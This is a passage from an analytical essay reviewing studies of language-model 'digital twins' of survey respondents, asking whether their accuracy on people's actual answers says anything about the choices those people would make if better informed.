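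How consistent people's answers appear depends partly on the time between the two tests. Park and colleagues compared their participants' consistency over two weeks with published reliability estimates for the same questions, based on people who answered them every two years. Consistency was higher over two weeks for 108 of 131 questions. With a longer gap, more participants would probably have changed their minds, which would have lowered their consistency and raised the twins' normalised accuracy without any improvement in the twins. The median gap was about four weeks in the repeated Twin-2K-500 answers that Ahn and colleagues used, so the two main studies use slightly different benchmarks.

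A short gap has the opposite problem, because people may remember what they answered. A participant who had no real opinion the first time may repeat her answer to be consistent or to finish sooner. Such repeated answers raise the benchmark and so lower the twin's normalised score. We can't tell from the rate of agreement alone how many people repeated an answer they remembered and how many would have given the same answer anyway.

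Learning something between the two rounds can also look like noise. Suppose the shopper who thinks Bayer is stronger reads the ingredients after the first survey and picks the store brand in the second. Her answers count as inconsistent, just as if she had picked at random, although her second choice is better informed.

If she doesn't read the ingredients, her mistake counts as consistency. Suppose she would pay at most $2 for a package of Bayer if she knew that the store brand was identical, and that her mistaken belief adds $4. Her answer on each occasion is then

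stated price = informed price + effect of the mistake + random variation.

She might say $6.10 in the first survey and $5.90 in the second. The $2 and the $4 are the same each time, so they cancel out when a researcher compares the two answers, leaving only the 20 cents of random variation. Asking her ten more times would give a better estimate of the random variation but would still not reveal the $4.

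## New questions put to the same people

To predict an informed choice, a twin has to predict answers to questions the person hasn't already answered. Withheld answers test this only partly, because they come from the same survey as the answers in the prompt. Peng and colleagues ran a harder test by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for new studies. Personal data made the twins slightly better at telling people apart, but barely brought their predictions closer to people's answers.

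### Nineteen new studies

Between April and June 2025, the researchers ran 19 studies, each with a subset of 1,784 of the participants. The subjects ranged from political news and luxury goods to online privacy and algorithms that screen job applicants. Some studies repeated published experiments, but others were unpublished or newly designed, so their results could not have been in the model's training data. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They gave each person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1, that person's answers to all 500 original questions, and then the same version of the study that the person took.

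To find out what the personal data contributed, the researchers reran the studies with only 14 demographic facts in the prompt, and again with nothing about the person.

| What the model received | Accuracy (with partial credit) | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
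| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins beat random answers by 0.119 in accuracy, and a model given no information about the person beat them by 0.105. So almost nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over guessing came from knowledge of how people in general answer. The difference in accuracy between using a person's 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant.

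Personal data made more difference to the across-person correlation. Predictions and answers correlated positively on 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured something about individuals. But the full twins' correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4 percent of the variation between people, and even that may overstate what they captured. The model with no personal data would have scored zero if everyone had seen the same questions. It scored 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model answered the versions differently. These differences probably account for some of the full twins' correlation too.

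People's own inconsistency could explain part of the shortfall, but the researchers did not retest the new questions to find out how much. They did compare the twins with gradient-boosted decision trees, which received the same personal data and also learned from other participants' answers to the new question. The trees needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' across-person correlation, which is impressive for the twins because they had seen nobody's answers. But even after training on 650 people, the trees' correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 original answers probably contain little information about how people respond to these new questions.

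The twins were not much better at predicting the average answer. Their average differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations, an error about as large as one would expect from surveying ten people. Adding personal data did not reduce this error.

The twins' results on familiar experiments were also a misleading guide to how they would do on unfamiliar ones. The twins showed a strong tendency to stay with whatever option they were given in a classic experiment on defaults, but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data.

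### Four distortions

Peng and colleagues describe four ways the twins distort the people they simulate, besides the excess knowledge and rationality already seen in the original twins.

They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answer of a full twin, which was given five hundred of a person's answers, was 0.252 of the answer range away from that person's answer, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave without information about anyone.

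A narrow spread is a serious fault in a simulated population, because a researcher relying on it would think people agreed more than they do. It is less clearly a fault in predictions about one person. Suppose shoppers rate Bayer from 1 to 7, with an average of 4, and there is weak evidence that one shopper likes it more than most. The best guess for her might be 4.5, even though few shoppers give ratings so close to the middle. If predictions correlate with answers at only 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation one fifth that of the answers. Some of the sameness that Peng and colleagues found may therefore be a sensible response to weak evidence.

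The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only twins (they differed by 0.132 of the range) than to the no-information answers or to people's own. Some closeness is unsurprising, since the same model produced both sets and both prompts contained the demographic facts. But the pattern is also what we would expect if age, income and party strongly influenced the full twins' answers, even with hundreds of more specific answers available. Such a twin might predict that a shopper would choose Bayer, based on her age and income, even though her other answers suggest that she looks for bargains.

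The researchers also found representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. An assistant that relied on twins would therefore tend to serve people with little schooling less well.

Finally, the twins' answers showed ideological leanings. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and that they would pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Their answers were also more favorable to technology, with greater acceptance of algorithmic hiring and lower ratings of how intrusive targeted advertising is. They rated ideas as less creative when the ideas came from a human. Such leanings can shift nearly every prediction in the same direction.

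Such errors are hard to foresee. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The average treatment effect among people fell within the experts' 95 percent confidence interval in all five, but the effect among twins fell outside it in three.

### Who departs from the average

A researcher who wants only an average still needs some human answers to check that the twins' average is right. How many she needs depends on how well the twins' predictions distinguish one person from another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "statistical substitutability" for the extent to which twins' predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid estimate of a stated quantity.

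Their method has two steps. Suppose a researcher has twins of 5,000 people and surveys another 500 people who also have twins. She first averages the predictions for the 5,000. Then she uses the 500, for whom she has both predictions and answers, to correct that average:

estimate = *w* × (average prediction for the 5,000) + average among the 500 of (answer − *w* × prediction).

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the predictions count. The correction removes any consistent bias, so the estimate will be right on average even if the twins are all too trusting. But the correction can't supply information about who answers above or below the average. If the predictions don't contain that information, the best weight is zero, and the estimate uses only the 500 answers the researcher collected.

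Even an unlimited supply of twins reduces the variance of the estimate by at most the square of the correlation between their predictions and people's answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is at most 4 percent. Twins can replace a tenth of the human participants only if the correlation exceeds the square root of 0.1, about 0.32.

In an experiment, predictions and answers can correlate even if the predictions capture nothing about individuals. This happens if, for example, one group reads a version of a story that makes nearly everyone's answers harsher, and the twins' predictions become harsher too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract each group's average from its members' answers and predictions, and correlate what is left.

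They applied this new test to 12 comparisons from the original Twin-2K-500 experiments, using the predictions that Toubia and colleagues had released. The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 were below 0.10. In the framing experiment, people's choices depended on whether the options described gains or losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, so the twins did well by the usual standard. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins' predictions gave practically no information about who departed from the average. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

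Wang and colleagues then simulated a study that had collected only 90 percent of the answers it needed. In 500 attempts at each of the 12 comparisons, the twins never made up for the missing 10 percent.

The same difficulty would arise with informed choices. If 30 percent of Bayer buyers would switch after learning about the ingredient, a set of twins could predict that percentage exactly and still be wrong about which buyers would switch.

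The original experiments may have been a poor test of the twins, since it isn't obvious how someone's personality would affect their response to framing. So Wang and colleagues added a question whose answer should depend heavily on a basic fact about the person. In 2020, Moore-Berg and colleagues had asked 1,056 Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties and to guess how the other side would rate them. Each side thought the other was about twice as hostile as it was. When six language models predicted these people's answers, the average correlations, again with group averages removed, ranged from 0.017 to 0.222. This was better than in most earlier comparisons, but the largest reduction in variance was still only 6.9 percent.

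### How close the new questions are to the old ones

One set of twins captured the differences between people much better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. They gave three openly available models up to 766 of each person's answers and withheld another 183. The best across-person correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in the study by Peng and colleagues, and the best accuracy was 78.8 percent.

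Personal data improved accuracy here. Qwen 3, one of the models, was about 65 percent accurate when the prompt contained nothing about the person, 70.6 percent with demographics and 76.2 percent with the full data. Most of the improvement came on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong. Moving from demographics to the full data raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

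Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey contains more distinctive information per question than Twin-2K-500 does. That may be right, but their withheld questions were also much closer to the questions in the prompt. They removed near-duplicates, but because they split one survey at random, a withheld question about someone's housing still came with many of her other answers about housing. Most of the 183 withheld questions were about people's circumstances, such as migration, housing, work and income, and only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. A high correlation on such questions shows that a twin can fill in missing facts about a person's life, which is different from predicting how she will react to something new.

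Zhang and Ma found more direct evidence that the relevance of the data matters more than the amount. They had twins predict people's answers to personality questionnaires and varied the information in the prompt. Using only the information most closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as using all of it, and occasionally better, while using only demographics did much worse. Kinzinger and Hartmann selected data by choosing the questions on which people's answers varied most, but this worked no better than choosing questions at random. They did not test selecting data by its relevance to the question the twin had to answer.

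Even when twins predict a score well, the answers that make it up may be related differently among twins than among people. Zhang and Ma use the term psychometric comparability for the general question of whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in twins as in people. An openness score, for instance, combines answers about art, ideas and imagination, and among people some of these answers are more closely tied to openness than others. In one of the two personality questionnaires, more than half of the items had significantly different ties to their traits among twins than among people. In the other, fewer than half did.

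Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins could use facts about people's circumstances. Using a survey that followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic, they told the models the date or what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised the date and the events, but the information barely changed how accurately they predicted people's answers. With one model, Gemma 4, accuracy stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 whatever information about the date and events the prompt included. So adding a relevant fact to the prompt does not guarantee that a twin will respond to it as the person did.

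### Predicting a choice without knowing the person

A language model can predict individual choices fairly well with no information about the individual. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to choose between pairs of invented life stories, picking the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered a person's work, family and cause of death, among other things, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the researchers published any results, so it could not have learned the answers.

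Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same life 61 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's choice matched a person's about 66 percent of the time when it answered directly, a correlation of 0.33, and about 68 percent when it reasoned first, a correlation of 0.36. So the model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, even though it was given no information about that person.

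This does not mean that GPT-5.4 understands people better than they understand one another, because the other person was expressing her own preference, not predicting anyone else's. People are also inconsistent. When participants saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent, and a consistent guess at what most people want will be right more often than the choice of one person, who may want something unusual and might choose differently on another day.

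To separate these explanations, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people follow their true preference most of the time and choose at random otherwise. Under this model, people answer at random 30 percent of the time, and for an average pair, 80 percent of people truly prefer one life and 20 percent prefer the other. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answered directly and in 92 percent when it reasoned first.

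By the same estimates, a predictor that always chose the majority's preference would match about 71 percent of people's choices, only 3 points more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 was therefore nearly as accurate as general knowledge of people would allow. A predictor based on each person's own true preference would match about 85 percent (calculated here from the study's estimates). Improving from 71 to 85 percent would require knowing which people belong to the minority.

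Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to supply some of that knowledge. They gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added the person's answers to eight questions on subjects such as money, work, risk and living longer. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. A digital twin receives far more information than this, although the eight questions were closely related to the choices. The researchers say their study cannot establish whether a model can reveal specific individuals' preferences.

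Models can also be uneven at predicting people in general. In a pilot for *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), GPT-4.1's average answers to 32 survey questions correlated with people's averages at 0.757. The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference between employment groups on 28 questions, but between ideological groups on only 12, fewer than expected by chance. Peng and colleagues likewise found lower across-person correlations on political questions.

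### Would better models or data help?

Defenders of digital twins can reply that these results are early and may improve with newer models, fine-tuning and richer interviews. There is some evidence on each of these changes.

Newer models have improved predictions about groups more than predictions about individuals. Peng and colleagues repeated their studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Setting GPT-4.1 to answer with as little randomness as possible gave their best result, raising the across-person correlation to 0.232. All the models they name date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better. Wang and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families on the partisan questions, and the newer model was closer to the true gaps between the parties in every family. The newer model's correlation with individuals' answers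 rose from 0.190 to 0.222 for GPT and from 0.017 to 0.111 for Llama, but fell slightly for Qwen.

Zhang and Ma's results on the original Twin-2K-500 experiments follow the same pattern. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects found among people, compared with seven for two earlier DeepSeek models, but it predicted individual answers slightly less accurately than those models did. In Park and colleagues' work, a newer model also did not make the interviews more useful.

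Having a model reason before it answers may help it tell people apart. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, reasoning hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the average across-person correlation by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, with no clear change for the third model.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task, here people's answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data and found no improvement over the ordinary version. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ten million choices from psychology experiments, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They caution that this may be due to the older Llama model or their own formatting. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a more encouraging result by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On completely new studies,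 these models' predictions were 12 to 13 percent closer than GPT-4o's to the distribution of people's answers. This is an improvement in predicting groups, and whether fine-tuning helps predict individuals remains an open question.

The case for better data is stronger, provided the data are relevant to the question. Length seems to matter little for Twin-2K-500, where a summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well. In the German study, accuracy rose as the researchers added questions, and it was higher with people's exact answers than with a written summary. One woman had chosen the lowest of six points for how annoyed she gets when others take her attention away. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, which left out how strongly she had answered.

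Interviews remain largely untested on new questions, because Peng and colleagues built their twins from questionnaires alone. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews were only about as useful as questionnaires for predicting withheld answers. They could still be more useful for predicting informed choices if interviewers asked about the right things. For example, knowing what a shopper believes about aspirin and what she wants from it would probably help more than asking her another hundred questions about her personality. None of these studies built twins from people's beliefs and reasons about the choice being predicted.

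## What accuracy on actual choices implies about informed choices

Suppose a digital twin correctly predicts 85 percent of a person's actual choices, and better information would change 20 percent of those choices. The same predictions could then match anywhere from 65 to 95 percent of her informed choices. The percentage depends on whether the twin's errors fall on the choices that information would change, and withheld answers don't show whether they do.

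### Scoring the same predictions twice

Suppose each choice has two options, such as Bayer or the store brand. A choice is affected if the actual and informed choices differ. Let *a* be the share of actual choices that the twin predicts correctly, *c* the share that are affected, and *x* the share that are unaffected and predicted correctly.

If a choice is unaffected, a prediction that is right about the actual choice is also right about the informed choice. These predictions make up *x*. If a choice is affected, the informed choice is the other option, so the twin is right about the informed choice exactly when it is wrong about the actual one. The twin correctly predicts the actual choice in *a* − *x* of the affected cases. That leaves *c* − (*a* − *x*) affected cases in which it misses the actual choice and is therefore right about the informed one. Adding the two kinds of success gives

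accuracy on informed choices = *x* + *c* − (*a* − *x*) = 2*x* + *c* − *a*.

A study that scores withheld answers measures only *a*. Even if we also knew *c*, we could only narrow *x* to a range. It is at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *c*, the share of unaffected choices. It is at least *a* − *c*, because affected choices contribute at most *c* to *a*. With *a* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.20, *x* is between 0.65 and 0.80, and accuracy on informed choices is between 0.65 and 0.95.

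The 0.85 here is raw accuracy, not the well-known normalised accuracy of 0.85. It is realistic for questions with two options, since Park and colleagues' combined twins matched 83.8 percent of yes/no answers. The 20 percent is a guess, but data on headache remedies make it plausible. Pharmacists choose national brands 17 percentage points less often than the average consumer does. If everyone would shop like a pharmacist once informed, at least 17 percent of these choices would change.

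The table compares two invented twins, A and B, on the same 100 choices, 20 of which are affected. It also includes a perfect copier, which always predicts what the person actually chooses.

| Predictor | Unaffected choices matched (of 80) | Affected choices matched (of 20) | Actual choices right | Informed choices right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin A | 68 | 17 | 85 | 71 |
| Twin B | 77 | 8 | 85 | 89 |
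| Perfect copier | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Twin A is 85 percent accurate on both the affected and the unaffected choices, as we would expect if its errors were unrelated to the person's mistakes. Twin B predicts nearly all the unaffected choices correctly but gets most of the affected ones wrong. The two twins would be equally accurate on withheld answers, although Twin B gets 18 more informed choices right.

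The perfect copier is a no-change baseline because it predicts that information would change none of the person's choices. Anyone who has recorded those choices can use this baseline without building a model, and it does better than Twin A. A twin can beat it only if the twin misses more affected choices than unaffected ones. Twin B does, with 12 misses on affected choices and 3 on unaffected ones, while Twin A has 3 and 12. Only a fifth of the choices are affected, so a twin whose errors fell at random would be very unlikely to beat the baseline.

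Making a twin more accurate about actual choices can therefore make it less accurate about informed ones. Suppose a developer trained Twin B further until it matched what the person actually chose in all 20 affected cases. It would then predict 97 actual choices correctly instead of 85, but only 77 informed choices instead of 89, because it would have learned to reproduce the person's mistakes.

With more than two options, a wrong prediction of a shopper's actual choice is less likely to match her informed choice. If the shelf holds three brands, a shopper who would give up Bayer might switch to either of the others, so a twin can be wrong about both her actual and her informed choice. The formula then gives the twin's maximum accuracy on informed choices, which it reaches only if every miss on an affected choice matches the informed choice. If these misses are spread evenly over the other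 options, the upper limit in the original example falls from 95 percent to 87.5 percent with three options and 85 percent with four. The lower limit stays at 65 percent because it describes a twin with no misses on affected choices.

Ratings and prices need a different calculation, because a prediction can be nearly right about both the actual and the informed answer. The twin's error about the informed answer can be as large as its error about the actual answer plus the amount that information would change the answer. If the error and the change partly cancel out, the twin's error about the informed answer can be as small as the difference between them. In the new studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average error was about a quarter of the answer range. If information changed people's answers by a tenth of the range on average, the twins' average error about informed answers could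 be between about 15 and 35 percent of the range.

All these limits apply when a researcher uses the same predictions for both actual and informed choices. She could instead ask the twin for a second prediction that supposes the person has learned certain facts. Accuracy on actual choices then places no mathematical limit on accuracy on informed ones, so a twin could predict every actual choice correctly and get every informed choice wrong. Whether a twin that is accurate on actual choices is also accurate on informed ones depends on how it makes its predictions.

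### Why success might carry over

One reason for optimism is that better information may leave most choices unchanged. Many people have drunk the same coffee every morning for years, and perhaps no fact about it would make them switch. If information would change only 2 percent of choices, a twin that is 85 percent accurate on actual choices must be between 83 and 87 percent accurate on informed ones. Someone who needs only good overall accuracy can then use actual choices as a stand-in for informed ones.

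But when few choices are affected, the no-change baseline is also very hard to beat, since it is right 98 percent of the time in this example. People who want informed choices predicted are usually interested in the affected ones, and a twin could be wrong about the informed choice in all of those and still be right 83 percent of the time overall. An assistant that reorders aspirin has to predict whether this shopper would switch, and a score that mostly reflects choices nobody would change is little help with that.

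A twin that predicts many different kinds of choice may have learned what the person values, which may be fairly stable even though her beliefs differ from one subject to the next. She may be wrong about aspirin, right about table salt and unsure about batteries. A model that has to predict all three purchases might do best by learning both that she wants good value and what she believes about each product. It could then replace her mistaken belief about aspirin with a correct one and predict what she would buy. If so, 85 percent accuracy across many subjects would be better evidence about informed choices than 85 percent accuracy on aspirin purchases alone.

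This argument has some force, because a model that has learned only that she buys Bayer aspirin has no basis for predicting which salt she buys. But it holds only if there is no easier way to predict a wide range of choices, and there may well be one. Decision trees with no account of anyone's reasons predicted withheld attitudes about as well as Park and colleagues' best prompted twins did. When the questions moved to new subjects, where knowing someone's values ought to help most, personal data barely improved accuracy.

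### Different values can explain the same choices

Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that a model had learned what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a machine infers what people want from what they do. They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function gives a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what she wants. Her planner turns those wants into actions, and contains all her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Together they produce her policy, which is what she does in every situation:

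policy = planner(reward function).

An observer sees only what a person does. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the person's whole policy and can predict her every action. They then prove that any reward function is compatible with that policy, given a suitable planner. For example, a planner that produces the actions the observer sees, whatever the person wants, fits every reward function.

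A shopper's regular purchases of Bayer, for example, are compatible with all of these explanations:

- She wants the strongest tablet and falsely believes that Bayer is stronger.
- She wants Bayer for its own sake and makes no mistake.
- She doesn't care which tablet she gets and buys Bayer automatically.
- She wants the store brand and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last explanation, even though it is absurd. They measure how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation in which she wants exactly what she does needs little more than a description of what she does. One that separates her wants from her mistakes has to specify how large each mistake is, including details such as why anchoring affects what people will pay for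 chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that she wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it. Reversing it adds only two minus signs to the program, one for her wants and one for her planner.

These results depend somewhat on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones. But the practical stakes can be high, because whatever an assistant does on the shopper's behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

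People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't establish them. They are fairly hopeful that a few such assumptions, combined with sufficient data, would be enough to infer the rest.

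Predicting an informed choice is easier than discovering what someone really wants. An informed choice is what a person would do after learning certain facts, so a twin that could predict her behaviour in every situation would predict her informed choices too, even if it was wrong about her values. Real twins have not been shown to do this, because researchers score them on choices that people make with their existing beliefs. The explanations "she wants strength" and "she wants Bayer" predict different choices only after she loses the false belief that Bayer is stronger.

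More data of the same kind can't show what the shopper would choose if she knew the fact, for the same reason that a retest can't reveal the effect of a mistake. Observing her choice after she has learned the fact could show this. But it wouldn't show whether the new choice is what she really wants or a second mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies fully to that question.

### Beliefs and assumptions that would help

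Researchers could learn a good deal by asking people what they believe. If the shopper already thinks the two tablets are equally strong, telling her so is unlikely to change her purchase. If she thinks Bayer is stronger, that belief may or may not be why she buys it. To help find out, researchers could ask how much more she would pay for an unfamiliar brand that really was stronger. If she would pay nothing extra, correcting her belief about strength probably won't change what she buys.

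Her other purchases are also informative, provided her values carry over from one product to another. Suppose she knows that all table salt is much the same, and buys the cheapest. This suggests that she doesn't care about brands as such, and that she would buy the cheaper aspirin if she knew it was the same as the more expensive one. But this inference assumes that she treats aspirin like salt, and perhaps she cares about brands only in medicine, where a manufacturing error could hurt her.

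Some assumptions can make the prediction worse. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning commonly assume that people usually choose what is best for them and otherwise err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption fails when people repeat the same mistake. Someone who buys Bayer every month because of one false belief will seem very fond of Bayer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that other researchers have instead assumed a specific kind of error, such as planning only a short way ahead, and then inferred both the error and the preferences from behaviour. To predict informed choices, researchers could similarly assume that a particular false belief affects the purchase, and measure that belief directly.

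Researchers also have to make an assumption about how learning affects people. The simplest is that a new fact changes the shopper's beliefs but not what she wants. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *conditional meta preferences*, describes normative assumptions as attempts to define how preferences depend on facts. Its example is someone who would want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would want to give it up if most of their social group did. To predict how this person would respond to a fact, a twin would need data on the group's beliefs as well as the evidence.

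### Twins that know more and reason better

Real twins often mispredict actual choices because they use information the person lacks or avoid an error she makes. If these mispredictions occur on affected choices, the twins may resemble Twin B and predict informed choices better than their scores suggest.

One Twin-2K-500 task tests how people make repeated guesses when they know the odds. Suppose a die has four red faces and two green ones. Guessing red every time will be right on two-thirds of rolls on average, while guessing red two-thirds of the time, to match the odds, will be right on five-ninths. Toubia and colleagues found that people chose the better strategy about 30 percent of the time, while the twins always chose it. Zhang and Ma got the same result from the twins with six other language models.

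The twins' answers matched people's actual choices about 30 percent of the time. Their accuracy as predictions of informed choices depends on how many people would adopt the better strategy after understanding why it works. It would be 100 percent if everyone would, but still only about 30 percent if nobody would change. The withheld answers are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth.

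For this task, the favourable assumption is quite plausible. Most people who want to guess correctly as often as possible would surely choose the better strategy once they understood it. The assumption is even more plausible for factual questions, since anyone who learns how many African countries belong to the United Nations can answer 54. Between 93 and almost 100 percent of the twins that Zhang and Ma built with three of their models gave that answer. But a twin can answer such questions correctly without any information about the person, because everyone's informed answer is the same. The shoppers who buy Bayer are a harder case, since only some of them would switch.

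In one study, Peng and colleagues asked 400 people about charges such as hotel resort fees. Each person saw six of 19 charges. People picked the correct definition of a charge from four options 51.75 percent of the time, and their twins did so 99.88 percent of the time. The researchers then showed people the correct definition and asked how fair the charge was, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). People's average rating was 3.28 and the twins' was 3.27.

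The knowledgeable twins agreed, on average, with people who had just received the same knowledge. This is encouraging, but nobody rated the charges before seeing the definitions, so the definitions may not have changed any ratings. If they didn't, the twins would have matched uninformed people just as well. Errors on individual charges also cancel out in the averages. For example, people rated ticket delivery fees as less fair than the twins did (2.56 versus 3.61) but toll-transponder fees on rental cars as fairer (4.15 versus 3.27).

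The same people then rated their support for government regulation of pricing. The twins' ratings were about 0.4 points more favourable on a seven-point scale and depended more than twice as strongly on political ideology. People had seen the definitions by then, so not knowing them can't explain the gap. Other relevant knowledge about pricing in the model might explain it, but it is at least as likely that the model's answers lean towards regulation whoever it simulates, and exaggerate how much liberals and conservatives disagree about it.

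The rival explanation for all these misses is that the model substitutes its own answer for the person's. Peng and colleagues instructed the model to simulate the person while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". A twin that gave a perfectly informed answer was therefore failing to follow its instructions, not predicting an informed choice. Its answer could still match the person's informed choice by accident, but if the answer is the model's own, there is no reason to expect it to differ between people whose informed choices differ.

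We can look for signs of substitution by changing the model and keeping the people the same. When asked about a risky vaccine, about 45 percent of people refused it. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates for twins built with five models, ranging from 0.2 percent with Gemma 4 to 9.4 percent with DeepSeek V3.1. All the twins were built from the same participants' data, so at least some of these rates must be wrong as estimates of how many participants would refuse if better informed. The number of human biases that the twins reproduced also varied widely by model. These differences aren't conclusive evidence of substitution, because some models might be better than others at predicting informed choices. But they show that the model has a large influence on how rational a person's twin appears.

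The twins aren't consistently rational either. A well-informed and careful chooser would ignore money she has already spent and can't recover. In the sunk-cost experiment, people bought more after spending such money, while the twins bought less with five of Zhang and Ma's six models, which is a different mistake. Peng and colleagues' twins stayed with the default option in the classic experiment but not in the new one, while people did the opposite. Familiarity with the published result explains this pattern much better than superior reasoning does.

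Even when a twin's answer reflects better reasoning, the person might reason equally well and choose differently. In the Allais problem, people choose between a safer lottery and a riskier one with a bigger prize. A second version removes the same chance of winning from both lotteries. According to a standard axiom of rational choice, this shouldn't affect which lottery a person prefers, but the choices of Toubia and colleagues' participants differed between the versions. The participants' twins all chose the safer lottery in both. Choosing the safer lottery both times satisfies the axiom, but so does choosing the riskier one both times, so the axiom doesn't determine which a particular participant would settle on.

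She might also reject the axiom. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answer to the Allais problem was rational. Some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Someone's choice after careful thought can therefore depend on which arguments she has heard.

Other differences between people and twins have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Almost all of Peng and colleagues' twins answered that their father's education ended with high school, although the participants' own answers varied widely. The demographic facts in the prompt did not include father's education, and the model apparently gave the same typical answer for nearly every participant. It would be unreasonable to interpret these answers as what the participants would say if they knew more about their fathers.

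About 45 percent of Toubia and colleagues' participants supported increased deportations, while 74 percent of their digital twins opposed them. Even though the twins draw on extra knowledge, this difference doesn't show that many supporters would change their minds if they knew more, because people can agree on the facts about immigration and still disagree about deportation. The twins' answers may reflect only the model's political leanings, so calling them informed could mean mistaking those leanings for what people would choose if they knew more.

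Peng and colleagues suggest that digital twins may be more promising as "well-informed advisors" than as copies of people. An adviser can usefully tell the shopper that the two packages contain the same drug, whether or not she then switches. A model can know everything the adviser knows about aspirin and still be unable to predict whether she will switch.

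## Tests in which people were given information

Researchers can test whether a model predicts how the shopper would respond to a fact by giving people information, asking what they now think, and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. In recent studies, models matched people's ordinary answers fairly well but often misjudged how much the information would change those answers. There is also little evidence that they could predict whose answers would change. All of these models had far less data about each person than the twins in the two main studies, so more detailed twins might do better.

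### Average effects

In the largest study, *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) had language models predict the results of a climate change experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Other researchers had randomly assigned each participant to one of 11 short interventions or a control group. In one intervention, participants were told that 99 percent of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. In another, they were asked to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and could have up to eight trees planted by completing an online task.

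Li and Ji gave three small models a short profile of each participant, covering age, gender, country, education, household possessions and political views. The profile also included the participant's estimate of how many climate scientists blame human activity for climate change. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt also contained its text. Each model then predicted the participant's answers.

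The researchers scored these predictions in two ways. Fit to ordinary answers is the average distance between a prediction and what the person actually answered. Accuracy about effects concerns the difference that an intervention makes. For each country and each intervention,

effect = average answer after the intervention − average answer in the control group.

The predicted effect is the same difference calculated from the model's predictions, and the error is the distance between the two effects. The table gives average errors in points out of 100, with a linear regression for comparison.

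| | Regression | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers: belief | 15.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| Individual answers: policy support | 13.9 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.2 |
| Individual answers: trees planted | 39.8 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
| Effects: belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
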